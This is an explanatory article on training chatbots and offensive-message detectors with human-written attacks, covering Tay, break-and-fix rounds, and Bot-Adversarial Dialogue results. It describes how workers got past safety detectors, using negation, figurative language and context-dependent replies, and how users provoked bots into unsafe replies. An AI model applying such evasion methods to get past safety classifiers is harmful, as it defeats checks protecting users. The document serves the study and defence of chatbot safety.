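# Human-written attacks as training data for dialogue and language models, and their limits against new attacks

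## What is training on human-written attacks?

Training on human-written attacks is a method for making chatbots and other language systems safer. People write attacks, which are inputs meant to make a model fail, for instance by giving an offensive or dangerous reply. Developers then train the model on these failures so that it stops repeating them. Researchers first applied the method to dialogue in the late 2010s, and AI companies now employ red teams, people who look for a model's failures by attacking it, for much the same purpose. But people find only some of the ways a model can fail, and a model that withstands those attacks may still fail against others.

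### Tay and the hostile user

The best-known early case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter on 23 March 2016 to learn how people talk from its conversations with users. Microsoft took it down in less than 24 hours, after it had posted racist, sexist and anti-Semitic messages, and blamed "a coordinated effort by some users". Peter Lee of Microsoft wrote that his team had built filters, run user studies and stress-tested the bot, and had prepared for many types of abuse but not for this one. PCWorld noted at the time that he did not explain how the attack worked. Many people believed that users got Tay to repeat their phrases and that the bot then added them to its vocabulary, but this explanation did not come from Microsoft.

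Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, thought the episode was foreseeable: software that changes itself in response to the public always has this weakness, so its developer should expect someone to exploit it. They also contrasted neural networks, which most learning software uses, with ordinary programs. An ordinary program's code does not change after release, and when a user reports an error, a programmer can usually trace it to particular lines and fix them. Nobody understands a neural network in that way, since its behaviour depends on a great many numbers that no person wrote.

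Even a chatbot that does not learn from its users can produce toxic language, because it may have picked up such language from the large amounts of internet conversation developers trained it on. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) named the production of harmful content the "Instigator (Tay) Effect" and cited a later chatbot, Luda, as another system from which users drew unsafe replies. Developers who train on attacks try to put hostile users' effort to use. They keep each attack, mark the model's response to it as wrong, and train the model against that response.

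### From secure programming to language

The format came from computer security. *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (Ruef, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) described a contest in three phases of about two weeks each. Teams first wrote a program to a published specification, such as a tamper-proof log for an art gallery's alarm system. Other teams then read the code and submitted test cases that made it misbehave. In the last phase the builders repaired their programs, and the organisers counted all the failing tests fixed by one repair as a single defect, deducting points only once.

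In the spring 2015 contest, 68 teams submitted 24,796 test cases. An automatic check against a reference program rejected 15,314 of them, and builders resolved 2,252 of the rest with 375 fixes, or about six failures per fix. This ratio is the appeal of the approach, because failures that look different often share a cause, and fixing that cause removes them all, including those nobody has reported. But a person had to confirm that each fix addressed only one flaw. Ruef and colleagues also warned that the contest was not guaranteed to find every defect, that breakers might look for the easy ones, and that builders might patch several symptoms separately instead of making one general repair. All three concerns also apply to language models, where it is much harder for a person to check a fix because retraining changes numbers throughout the network and leaves no patch to read.

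In *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems*, Ettinger, Rao and colleagues (2017) applied the contest to language processing. They argued that systems trained on typical text learn to ignore what is rare in it. Negation, for example, is infrequent enough that a system can ignore it with little effect on its performance. They added that users will attack any released system "for fun". In the main task, builders supplied programs that judged whether a film review was favourable. Breakers took a real sentence and altered it slightly, and the pair counted as a break if the program got one sentence right and the other wrong. Between 24% and 29% of the pairs broke each of the six programs. The third stage was scoring, and there was no repair phase.

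Two years later, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) restored the repair step in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*. Over several rounds, paid online workers tried to break a detector of offensive messages, and the researchers retrained it to fix the failures.

### Models, classifiers and scores

A language model is a neural network that, given some text, assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. It writes a reply by picking one of these pieces, adding it to the text and repeating, so the probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its pieces. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the output is wrong and low when it is right. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of further training on a smaller, more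 carefully chosen set of examples, and developers usually add attacks to the training data at this stage.

A safety classifier labels a message as safe or unsafe instead of replying to it. Developers can use one to check users' messages, the chatbot's replies, or both. Dinan and colleagues built one in 2019 by adding a final layer with two outputs to a language network that others had trained on general text, then fine-tuning the whole network on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages.

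Only about one in ten of those comments was offensive, so accuracy is a poor measure because a classifier that called everything safe would be right about 90% of the time and catch nothing. Researchers therefore report precision, the share of flagged messages that are offensive, and recall, the share of offensive messages that are flagged. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), on a scale from 0 to 100. If 100 messages in a thousand are offensive and a classifier flags 80, of which 60 are offensive, its precision is 75%, its recall 60% and its F1 about 67. F1 is low when either quantity is low, so a classifier cannot score well by flagging everything or almost nothing. The score also depends on which class is measured. When Dinan and colleagues weighted F1 by how common each class was in the Wikipedia comments, a simple word-averaging classifier scored 94.8 and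 the fine-tuned network 96.7. The gap was much wider on the offensive class alone, where they scored 71.4 and 83.4.

### A failure shows what to avoid

A successful attack gives the developer a negative example, which is an output, or an input together with its output, marked as wrong. For a classifier with two labels, this provides nearly all the correction needed, since a message that is not safe must be unsafe. But people who try to get offensive messages past a detector write only offensive messages, and a classifier trained only on those could learn to flag everything. To avoid this, Dinan and colleagues had to add nine safe messages for each offensive one.

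An attack leaves much more unspecified when the model being trained writes replies. Knowing that one reply was bad rules out only that reply and leaves countless others, including a polite refusal, a helpful answer to a harmless reading of the question, and gibberish. Developers have to supply the rest of the training signal. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) does this with a loss that has several terms. One term lowers the probability of the harmful reply, and this is the only term the attack supplies. Another raises the probability of a refusal. A third penalises the model for drifting from its earlier behaviour on ordinary conversations, because safety training can otherwise wreck the model.

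### What people do that algorithms did not

Algorithms can also generate attacks. In a large literature that began with image recognition, an algorithm starts from an input that the model handles correctly and searches for a small change that makes the model fail. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, objected that real attackers seldom limit themselves to small changes. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally will crop the picture or re-film a television screen, and his viewers do not mind that the change is obvious. Gilmer and colleagues ranked attackers by their freedom, from those who may make only undetectable changes to those who may submit anything at all. A chatbot's user is close to the latter, because he has no original text to stay near and can write whatever brings out the reply he wants.

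In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) had 43 online workers attack a film-review classifier that was right 93.8% of the time on ordinary reviews. When the workers wrote their own reviews, 80% of their attempts fooled the classifier. When they could only swap single words in an existing review, and had to keep its meaning and grammar, 49% did. Two of the four algorithms tested on the same reviews succeeded at least 99% of the time. Independent readers also judged that only 58% of the workers' successful word swaps kept the review's verdict, against 93% for one of those two algorithms. People were thus mediocre at attacking with small edits, although they needed only about 11 tries at the model for each success, while some algorithms needed thousands. The 80% figure comes from a warm-up exercise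 and deserves less weight than the rest, but it fits the view that people attack most effectively when they can write freely.

The 2017 language contest showed the same pattern. The two teams whose members devised their changes by hand scored 31 and 29, and the two that generated theirs largely by machine scored 19 and 7. Four teams is a very small sample, and algorithms have since advanced. Hu and colleagues, for instance, use a language model to write whole prompts. Still, the earlier difference between human and machine attacks explains why researchers who worried about chatbots asked people to write attacks. This practice is usually called adversarial data collection, which means gathering examples from people who see the model's answers and try to fool it.

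### Two objectives

Write θ for the model's parameters, A for the set of all possible attacks, and L(θ, a) for the loss when the model meets attack a. A developer who wants a safe model would like to solve this problem:

Ideal: choose θ to minimise the largest value of L(θ, a) over every attack a in A.

What the developer has is a list of n attacks that people happened to find, a₁ to aₙ. Training on them solves a different problem:

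Practical: choose θ to minimise the average, [L(θ, a₁) + … + L(θ, aₙ)] ÷ n.

The average loss over a list of collected attacks can never exceed the maximum loss over all possible attacks, so the average can make a model look safer than it is, but never less safe. A model could have an average loss of zero on a thousand collected attacks and still fail every time on another one. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, made a version of this point for image classifiers. They compared the loss on the worst nearby input with the loss against one particular attacker, and called the difference the model's "obscurity" to that attacker, because it reflects failures that exist but that the attacker does not find. They then attacked several published defences with a stronger search. One defence that had kept 75% accuracy in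 the original kind of test dropped to 0%, and another fell from 75% to below 10%. A network trained on attacks computed by an algorithm stayed close to its original 47%. Training on attacks can therefore produce real robustness, but Uesato and colleagues concluded that it depends on an efficient way of finding the attacks that exist. For images, an algorithm could do much of the searching, but when people search, what they find is limited by their numbers, patience and imagination.

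Nobody can compute the ideal objective for language, since that would mean trying every possible text. It would also be a bad objective on its own, because a model that refused every request would do very well on the worst attack but be useless. Over-refusal, which means refusing or deflecting harmless requests, is therefore a risk in all work of this kind.

Hu and colleagues give a less strict version of the ideal, an average over all natural language of the worst variant near each example. They split the shortfall into two parts. One arises because training does not find the worst variant near the examples it has, and the other because those examples cover too little of the language. They argue that researchers have worked hard on finding the worst variants but neglected coverage, and that this explains why a model may refuse an elaborate, computer-optimised attack and then comply when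 someone merely translates or rewords the same request.

### Three kinds of unseen attack

An unseen attack is one that is not in the training data, and some kinds of unseen attack are much harder for a model to handle than others.

The least novel kind of new attack is another example of a known method. A user might, for instance, write a new insult disguised as a figure of speech when the training data already contain such insults. A trained model should handle new examples from a familiar source, but it does not always do so. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which classifiers remained somewhat vulnerable to the method that had produced their training attacks.

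Attacks that use a new method or setting, such as another language, an encoded message, a much longer conversation or a picture in place of text, are harder to defend against. They involve a distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it meets in use. Casper and colleagues observe that training on attacks tends to work poorly under such shifts. In one experiment, they trained versions of an image classifier against one family of small computed changes and tested them on 18 other kinds of attack. Most versions were more vulnerable to those other attacks than the classifier had been before the training.

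Attacks fitted to the retrained model are the hardest to prepare for. Gilmer and colleagues attribute this to who moves first. A defender can learn from a sample of attacks if the attacker's procedure ignores the defender's model, because the inputs then come from a fixed source. An attacker who studies the model and adapts is not a fixed source, because each repair changes what he tries next. Some old attacks may still be useful. Hu and colleagues distinguish attacks that exploit a single model's quirks, which rarely work on another, from natural-sounding ones, which work on many models because developers train them on much the same text. The natural-sounding attacks are worth trying again on a model's successor. To find other attacks, the defender has to go back to the attackers after every repair. Developers do this in break-and-fix rounds, in which people attack the current model and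 developers retrain it on the attacks that worked.

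## How does a break-and-fix round work?

Dinan and colleagues' 2019 experiment at Facebook AI Research shows every step of a break-and-fix round, with enough data to tell where the method worked and where it did not. The workers attacked a detector of offensive messages, not a chatbot, which kept the repair simple. The experiment was early work in the field, since *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) lists only nine datasets from 2020 or before among the 144 open datasets it reviews on the safety of language models.

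### Building, breaking and fixing

The researchers started with the detector described above, which they had trained on Wikipedia comments. Its underlying network was BERT, which Google released in 2018. They then paid online workers to write messages that the workers considered offensive but the detector would label "safe". The detector labelled each message at once, and the worker won a point if the label was "safe". Each game offered five points, with two tries for each. The points had no cash value, though the researchers paid bonuses for good effort. Half the time they gave the worker a topic, such as commuting or Gouda cheese, to keep the messages varied.

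The instructions described an offensive message as one that would be out of place in a friendly chat with a new online acquaintance, which left the judgement to the workers. A worker could also have won a point by writing a harmless message and calling it offensive, but Dinan and colleagues report that the messages they collected were clearly offensive.

After collecting 1,000 messages that had passed as safe, the researchers retrained the detector, using 800 of them for training, 100 for adjusting settings and 100 for testing. They added safe messages to each set from recorded small talk between strangers, and two workers had checked each of these. The new detector trained on the Wikipedia comments and all the attacks so far, because a network that trains only on the newest examples can lose what it learned from older ones. The researchers used the 100 adjustment messages to choose how much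 weight to give the attacks relative to the Wikipedia comments, and how readily the detector should flag a message.

Then the workers attacked again. From the second round on, a message counted only if both the original detector and the newest one labelled it safe. Adversarial data collection is called dynamic when the model changes between rounds. Three rounds produced 3,000 attacks.

As a control, the researchers collected another 3,000 offensive messages under the same instructions but with no detector to beat, and trained detectors on those. This comparison helps separate the effect of writing messages to beat a detector from the effect of simply adding offensive chat messages to a training set of Wikipedia comments.

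### How the attacks changed

Workers swore less and used negation more when they had a detector to beat. A standard list of English obscenities matched 18.2% of the control messages, which were written with no detector to beat, but only 2.6% of the attacks in round 1, 1.5% in round 2 and 1.2% in round 3. The word "not" appeared in 2.8% of the control messages, 5.8% of the attacks in round 1, 5.5% in round 2 and 9.8% in round 3.

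Dinan and colleagues also had people label 100 control messages and 100 attacks from round 1 without knowing which were which. Figurative language appeared in 19 of the attacks and 11 of the control messages. Fourteen attacks and eight control messages were offensive only to a reader with some knowledge of the world, such as which animals many cultures refuse to eat. Bullying made up 28% of the attacks and 60% of the control messages, while messages against protected groups, such as religious or ethnic minorities, made up 25% of the attacks and 16% of the control messages. With samples of this size, a difference of a few messages could be chance, but the difference in bullying is too large for that.

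Part of this change is automatic, because the original detector was good at spotting swear words, so messages that contained them rarely got through to the collection. This filtering would have removed most of the profanity even if the workers had never changed their approach. But it gives the developer a set of examples concentrated where the detector is weak, which ordinary collection does not.

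### Scores on the collected attacks

The table gives F1 on offensive messages for five of the detectors. None had trained on the test messages.

| Detector | Control messages | Round 1 attacks | Round 2 attacks | Round 3 attacks | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained on 3,000 control messages | 88.0 | 68.6 | 31.8 | 13.7 | 41.8 |
| Retrained after round 1 | 83.0 | 71.8 | 0 | 32.1 | 40.6 |
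| Retrained after round 2 | 85.3 | 79.0 | 64.4 | 0 | 55.5 |
| Retrained after round 3 | 83.7 | 78.2 | 62.1 | 59.9 | 67.6 |

The zeros follow from how the researchers chose the messages. They kept an attack only if the original detector and the newest one had both labelled it safe, so both detectors have a recall of zero on those attacks, and therefore an F1 of zero. Even a detector that missed only one message in a thousand would score zero on such a set, provided that the workers kept trying until they had found enough of its misses. The same selection effect occurs outside experiments. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) notes that a safety classifier was already screening the public chatbot BlenderBot 3, so any safety failure in the records is one that the classifier missed.

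It is more useful to compare the detector trained on all three rounds of attacks with the one trained on as many control messages, because neither was used to choose the test attacks. Of the 300 test attacks, the attack-trained detector caught 195 and the control-trained detector caught 86. The difference was greatest in round 3, where they caught 50 and 8 of the 100 attacks. Adding more control messages did not help in that round, as detectors trained on one, two and three batches caught 7, 10 and 8 attacks. Training on ordinary offensive messages taught the network to recognise many of the easier attacks but almost none of the later ones.

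The test probably favours the attack-trained detector somewhat. The control-trained detector was built on the same network and the same Wikipedia comments as the detectors that filtered the attacks, so it is likely to miss some of the same attacks they did. The attack-trained detector was trained on 800 other attacks from each of the three rounds, so the test attacks were new examples of methods it had already seen. It still missed half of the test attacks from round 3.

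Training on attacks did not make the detector much worse at recognising plain offence. It scored 83.7 on the control messages, compared with 68.1 for the original detector and 88.0 for the detector trained on such messages. It caught 92% of the offensive messages, compared with 85% for the control-trained detector, but it also flagged more harmless ones, and its false alarms on ordinary Wikipedia comments rose.

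In the table, the detector retrained after round 1 scored 32.1 on the attacks from round 3 because it caught 22 of the 100. All 22 had got past the detector retrained after round 2, which had trained on the same data plus another round of attacks. Retraining doesn't guarantee that earlier fixes will keep working, because it moves the whole boundary between safe and offensive, and some messages that were classified correctly before can be misclassified afterward.

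### How many messages got through

The share of all submitted messages that passed as safe is more informative than F1 because it includes the attacks that failed. It is the attack success rate of people who were trying to beat that particular detector. In round 1, 74.3% of messages got past the original detector. In round 2, 31.1% got past both the original and the retrained detector, and in round 3 the figure was 18.3%.

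Nearly all the extra protection in the two later rounds came from retraining rather than from the stricter rule that a message had to beat two detectors. The original detector rarely caught a message that the newer one had missed (less than 1% of the time in those rounds).

Another possible explanation is that the workers grew tired or careless and wrote weaker attacks. We can check this in Dinan and colleagues' records, because both detectors labelled every message. The table below adds up the messages that the original detector passed, whether or not the newer one also passed them. The last row comes from a fourth collection, in which workers attacked within a conversation.

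| Collection | Passed the original detector | Passed the newest detector | Passed both | Share of the original's misses that the newest caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 74.3% | – | – | – |
| Round 2 | 75.8% | 31.7% | 31.1% | 59% |
| Round 3 | 83.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% | 78% |
| In a conversation | 94.5% | 78.2% | 76.8% | 19% |

The attacks became stronger against the original detector, which would have passed 83.2% of the messages in round 3, compared with 74.3% in round 1. The workers were learning, yet fewer of their messages got past the updated detectors. This is the experiment's best evidence that break-and-fix rounds work against repeated attacks of one kind, because the workers were free to write something new and could see at once whether it had worked.

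As the success rate fell, each new attack took more messages to collect. If the researchers kept every message that passed, 1,000 attacks took about 1,350 messages in round 1, 3,200 in round 2 and 5,500 in round 3. For a developer who continues this way, failures become rarer but don't disappear. Even in round 3, workers won an average of 1.6 points out of 5, so someone with two tries succeeded about a third of the time.

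No workers attacked the control-trained detector, so we can't tell from the success rates how much of the fall came from training on attacks and how much would have followed from any 1,000 or 2,000 extra offensive chat messages. The F1 scores suggest that attacks helped considerably more, but those scores have the selection problem already described. The researchers also moved the final detector straight to a different setting without having anyone attack it with single messages.

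### Attacks inside a conversation

In the fourth collection, workers saw part of a friendly chat between two strangers and had to continue it with an offensive reply. They again faced the original detector, along with the one retrained after round 3. Both had been trained only on single messages. The other rules were much the same, with five conversations per game and two tries at each. The share of messages that passed both detectors rose to 76.8%, slightly higher than before any retraining.

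Workers had found that they could suggest something offensive without saying it. A "yes" is harmless as an answer to most questions, but not when the other person has just asked whether to hurt himself. Replies could also be shorter, because the conversation supplied the rest of the meaning. These attacks averaged 37 characters, compared with 46 in round 3. Only 1.6% contained profanity. Workers also needed negation less, so "not" appeared in 4.9% of the attacks, about half its share in round 3.

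The size of the jump is uncertain, because two of the published figures do not agree. If each message passes with probability p, and a worker has two tries at each of five points, the expected score is

5 × [1 − (1 − p)²].

For the first three rounds this gives 4.67, 2.63 and 1.66, close to the reported averages of 4.56, 2.56 and 1.6. For the conversations, a success rate of 76.8% should give a score of about 4.7, but Dinan and colleagues report 2.89, which would correspond to a success rate of about 35%, and do not explain the difference. Even 35% is nearly twice the rate in round 3 and slightly above the rate in round 2, so the change of setting clearly undid much of the earlier progress, though perhaps not all of it.

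The detector failed partly because it read one message at a time. Earlier rounds had improved its judgement of wording, but the new attacks depended on the preceding conversation, which it never received. Such a detector must give the same "yes" the same label whatever question came before it. If the reply is harmless in one conversation and cruel in another, the detector will be wrong about one of them, and further rounds with single messages could not change that.

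The repair therefore required changing the detector's input as well as adding training data. The researchers collected 3,000 of these attacks and trained several detectors on them, some with the preceding conversation and some without. Adding the conversation lowered the F1 of a simple word-averaging classifier from 37.1 to 23.6, probably because averaging mixes the words of the reply with everything said before. BERT improved from 56.8 to 60.5 when the conversation and reply were combined into one text. It did best when the researchers also marked each word as part of the conversation or the reply, scoring 66.4 with the conversation and 59.0 without it. These scores are averages over five training runs, which typically varied by two or three points, so the 7.4-point gain is unlikely to be chance.

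The 59.0 matters as much as the 66.4. A detector that never saw the conversation could still recognise many of the attacks after training on similar ones, so the wording alone was often enough to identify them. Some of the clues in that wording may have had little to do with offence. All the safe replies in the test came from friendly small talk, so a network could gain points by learning how people write when they are trying to beat a detector. The experiment ended with this repair, and no workers attacked the new detector, so there is no success rate to compare with the 76.8%.

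### Later tests of the conversational detector

Dinan and colleagues released their data and trained detectors, so other researchers could test the detectors on different material. For *On the Safety of Conversational Models*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) assembled about 11,000 pairs of a message and a reply. Every reply was harmless by itself, but some were unsafe as responses to the message before them. On the test pairs, the 2019 detector that reads the conversation had an F1 of 59.3, averaged over the safe and unsafe classes, compared with 50.8 for random labels. Sun and colleagues suspect that detectors of this sort learn to largely ignore the conversation, because so many unsafe replies in their training data are recognisable from the wording alone. The 59.0 in the original experiment fits that explanation.

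Sun and colleagues' test was also harsh, since it counted as unsafe some things that the 2019 workers had no reason to write, such as medical advice from an unqualified chatbot. This wider definition of harm explains part of the low score. But the task was learnable, as a classifier that Sun's team trained on its own pairs reached 85.7.

A developer who looked only at ordinary users' comments could reasonably have concluded that a detector doesn't need context. In *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) gave 250 randomly chosen Wikipedia comments to two groups of people, only one of which could see the preceding comment and the discussion title. The groups disagreed on 13 comments, or 5.2%. The researchers also trained classifiers on 20,000 comments and found no evidence that context improved them. A follow-up, *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational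 Context* (2021), suggested that context may visibly help only with posts whose meaning depends strongly on what came before. Such posts are rare in ordinary discussion, but attackers wrote thousands of them once they had a conversation to work with.

Context still matters in current systems. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared two systems at Anthropic. The newer one used a classifier that judged replies together with the conversation, while the older one used a pair of classifiers that judged inputs and outputs separately. The older system had 2.2 times as many serious failures per human attack attempt, but this estimate rests on only 13 failures for the older system and two for the newer one.

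The 2019 detectors were also limited because they were trained only on conversations between people. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) tested the conversational detector on exchanges in which workers had tried to provoke a chatbot, and it scored 48.3. A classifier with better general training and the same offensive-message data did much better on the 2019 attacks, scoring 80.4, but scored only 61.0 on the new ones. A classifier trained on attacks against chatbots scored 80.8 on the new ones.

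## How were attacks on a chatbot used to make its replies safer?

In Dinan and colleagues' 2019 experiment, workers wrote offensive messages and tried to get them past a detector. Someone who attacks a chatbot instead tries to make the bot write the offensive message. Xu, Ju and colleagues had workers attack chatbots this way in *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents* (2021), a conference paper based on their 2020 *Recipes* report. The main target was BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters. Facebook had trained it on 1.5 billion examples from the discussion site Reddit, then fine-tuned it on smaller sets of friendly conversations that paid workers had written.

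### Provoking the bot

Each conversation lasted about 14 messages. The worker spoke first and was instructed to chat naturally while trying to goad the bot into an unsafe reply. After each reply, the worker marked it safe or unsafe and, if it was unsafe, guessed how many people would object to it, from almost nobody to more than half the population. Three other people then checked the labels.

The researchers collected 5,784 conversations containing 78,874 messages, about 40% of them offensive. Workers wrote most of the offensive messages, but roughly 9,000 came from the bots, and 79% of the conversations included at least one offensive bot reply. The bots replied offensively to about a third of workers' offensive messages and to 12.9% of their harmless-looking ones. With practice, workers got better at drawing out offensive replies.

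The labels are less certain than they appear from these counts. In a separate exercise, at least three people sorted each message by type of offence. Their agreement on whether a message was offensive was 0.53, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Xu and colleagues note that this is normal for such work, but no classifier could match every label when people disagreed on them.

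### Why deleting offensive text was not enough

Removing offensive text from a chatbot's training data can make its replies less offensive in ordinary conversation. Xu and colleagues trained smaller chatbots from scratch, with 400 million parameters, and used an automatic classifier to check their replies to Reddit conversations. The classifier flagged 15.9% of replies from a bot trained on all the data. When the researchers first deleted every exchange that contained a flagged message from the training data, the figure fell to 5.8%.

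But a bot trained this way has no examples of how to respond to an insult, and it still has to reply when a user insults it. Xu and colleagues point out that their models often copied words from the user's message and tended to agree with the user, so a bot trained without offensive text could still repeat a slur or endorse a cruel remark. They also cite earlier studies in which people were more aggressive and profane toward chatbots than toward other people.

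Tests with attacks support this explanation. DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot whose developers had removed offensive Reddit forums from its training data, gave acceptable replies to only 52.8% of a set of attacks. BlenderBot's fine-tuning on polite conversation reduced the share of flagged replies in small talk from 8.1% to 1.8%, but did not improve its replies to the attacks. The fine-tuned bot gave acceptable replies to 55.0% of them, compared with 57.2% for the version trained only on Reddit, so politeness toward friendly users was a poor guide to how a bot would respond to hostile ones.

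### Screening replies or retraining the bot

Xu and colleagues tried two ways of teaching the bot what to do instead. One was a two-stage system, in which a safety classifier stands between the user and the bot:

1. The classifier checks the user's message.
2. The bot writes a reply, and the classifier checks that too.
3. If the classifier flags either one, the system discards the reply and offers to talk about something else, picking the subject at random from 1,087 topics judged safe.
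4. The substitute reply becomes part of the conversation, so the bot can respond sensibly to whatever the user says next.

The researchers trained the classifier on the new labelled conversations together with the Wikipedia comments and the 2019 messages. Their best version used the preceding messages as well as the one it was classifying. The bot's own parameters did not change, which makes such a system easy to update, but anyone who downloads the bot can remove the classifier.

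The other method, "baked-in" training, puts the change of subject into the bot. Suppose a training example consists of a conversation x and the reply y that a person gave. A classifier checks the last message in x and the reply y, and the researchers then set a new target y′:

y′ = a change of subject, if the classifier flags either one; otherwise y′ = y.

Training then raises the probability of y′ given x, as usual. The bot still reads the offensive message, but it learns to change the subject instead of imitating the human reply. The classifier runs before release, so it isn't needed when the bot is in use.

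The researchers also had to decide how often the bot should see the altered examples. In one series of bots, increasing the examples' weight from 0.1 to 1.5 cut the share of flagged replies to Reddit conversations from 7.5% to 0.9%, but raised the share of those conversations in which the bot changed the subject from 0.2% to 66.1%. In friendly small talk, where there was little to avoid, the bot with the highest weight changed the subject only 0.2% of the time.

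Later training could also erase the behaviour. A small bot trained from scratch with altered examples gave almost no flagged replies (0.05%), although it changed the subject too often. Ordinary fine-tuning on friendly conversations then raised that figure to 13.2%. It fell to 0.2% only when the researchers mixed a large share of altered examples into the fine-tuning data.

### Replies to held-out attacks

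To compare the systems, Xu and colleagues set aside 180 conversations in which workers had attacked a bot. The conversations came in equal numbers from attacks on six bots, so that the test would not depend on one bot's weaknesses. Each system wrote the next reply, and three people judged whether it was acceptable.

A bot that always changed the subject would do very well on this test but be tiresome to talk to. The researchers therefore also had people chat normally with each system. Other people compared these chats with chats from plain BlenderBot and said which partner they would prefer for a long conversation. The last column gives the share of replies in the normal chats that changed the subject.

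| System | Acceptable replies to attacks | Preferred to plain BlenderBot | Changes of subject in normal chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BlenderBot | 55.0% | – | – |
| With the 2019 conversational classifier | 78.2% | 55% | 4.9% |
| With a better classifier, without the new data | 87.2% | 45% | 2.6% |
| With a larger classifier, also trained on machine-labelled text | 83.9% | 51% | 0.3% |
| With a classifier trained on the new data | 94.4% | 47% | 0.3% |
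| The same, plus a sensitive-topic classifier | 96.6% | 51% | 4.8% |
| Baked-in, using the better classifier | 75.6% | 46% | 0.0% |
| Baked-in, using the larger classifier | 78.3% | 49% | 0.5% |

Most of the improvement came from adding the better classifier, which had trained on the 2019 attacks but none of the attacks on bots. It raised the number of acceptable replies from 99 to 157 out of 180, and training on the new data raised it to 170. If the last two results are treated as independent samples, the 95% range for the difference between them is roughly 1 to 13 percentage points, so the new data probably helped, but the test is too small to show by how much. The worst failures, replies that judges thought most people would find unsafe, fell from 22 (12.2%) with plain BlenderBot to one with the system trained on the new data.

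None of the preferences in the table differed significantly from an even split, so the researchers found no clear loss of engagingness. But when they trained a bot to give a bland apology instead of changing the subject, only 40% of people preferred it to plain BlenderBot, a significant loss. Only 37% preferred a bot that relied solely on a classifier for sensitive topics such as politics and medical advice, which changed the subject in 8.0% of normal replies.

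The table may understate how well baked-in training works, because the researchers altered the training examples with classifiers that had never seen the new data. Nobody tested a baked-in bot that used the best classifier. A fairer comparison is with the two-stage systems that used the same classifiers, but the baked-in bots still did worse, scoring 75.6% against 87.2% and 78.3% against 83.9%. A separate classifier checks every message as it arrives, while a baked-in bot has to generalise from examples the classifier changed during training.

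The test also favoured the system trained on the new data. Its training attacks and the test attacks came from the same collection, which used the same instructions and largely the same bots, so the test attacks were mostly new examples of familiar methods. In addition, 30 of the 180 test conversations were attacks on the system that scored 87.2%, and workers could see what its classifier missed and adjust. The system that scored 94.4% had not been built yet, so none of the conversations were attacks on it.

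Workers attacked only the earlier systems live, so the study completed just one break-and-fix round and didn't measure how well the retrained system held up against people trying to get around the fix. During the collection, 29.4% of plain BlenderBot's replies were offensive, compared with 22.4% for the bot with the 2019 classifier and 9.9% for the one with the better classifier. Xu and colleagues caution against ranking the bots by these figures, since the workers' skill changed over time. At the 9.9% rate, the chance of at least one offensive reply in a conversation with seven replies would be 1 − (1 − 0.099)⁷, or about 52%, if each reply were an independent trial. Failures probably cluster in some conversations, which would make the true figure lower.

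Some failures remained in the fixed test. In two examples that Xu and colleagues published, the user asked a leading question with no offensive language, and the bot answered it directly. The classifier flagged neither the question nor the answer.

### From attacks on a detector to attacks on a bot

Classifiers trained on the 2019 attacks but not on the new ones did much worse on attacks against a bot, as the earlier scores showed. The next table, which gives F1 on offensive messages, adds other classifiers that help explain why.

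| Classifier | 2019 attacks on a detector | New attacks on bots |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 conversational detector | 51.4 | 48.3 |
| Better classifier, without the new data | 80.4 | 61.0 |
| A larger version | 85.9 | 60.7 |
| Larger, also trained on machine-labelled text | 80.0 | 61.5 |
| Trained on the new data, reading one message | 81.9 | 78.3 |
| Trained on the new data, reading the conversation | 83.9 | 80.8 |

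Neither a larger network nor extra machine-labelled text prevented the drop. The larger network gained 5.5 points on the 2019 attacks but nothing on the new ones. A developer who tested only on the 2019 attacks would have seen progress that did not carry over to conversations with a chatbot.

The drop is more serious than it looks, because offensive messages were much more common in the new test. They made up 944 of its 2,598 messages, so a classifier that flagged every message would have an F1 of 53.3 (36.3% precision and 100% recall). A score of 61 is only a little better than that, and the 2019 detector's 48.3 is worse. In the 2019 test, where one message in ten was offensive, the same classifier would have scored only 18.2.

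The selection effect that produced zeros in the 2019 experiment explains little of this. Three of the classifiers in the table had guarded bots during the collection, so the offensive replies recorded from those bots were ones the classifiers had missed. But such replies made up only about 1,300 of the roughly 31,000 offensive messages.

The classifiers trained on the new data remained good at recognising the old attacks. Most of their gain on the new attacks came from the examples themselves, since a classifier that read one message at a time reached 78.3. Xu and colleagues conclude that the adversarial nature of the data mattered most. Their experiment does not fully establish this, because the new data was also much larger than the old and included messages written by chatbots, which none of the earlier labelled data did. They did not train a classifier on ordinary conversations with bots,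 labelled in the same way, which would have been the equivalent of the control messages in the 2019 experiment.

### What later chatbots did with the data

Xu and colleagues released the conversations, the fixed tests and the trained classifier, and Facebook (now Meta) used the data in its next chatbots. *BlenderBot 2.0*, a page from ParlAI, Facebook's platform for dialogue research, describes a different form of baked-in training for the 2021 model. The bot learned to add a marker to the end of any unsafe reply, so developers could decide what to do with those replies. Automatic tools flagged 5.0% of this bot's replies to attacks, compared with 23.3% for the original BlenderBot. ParlAI still advised developers to add a safety layer.

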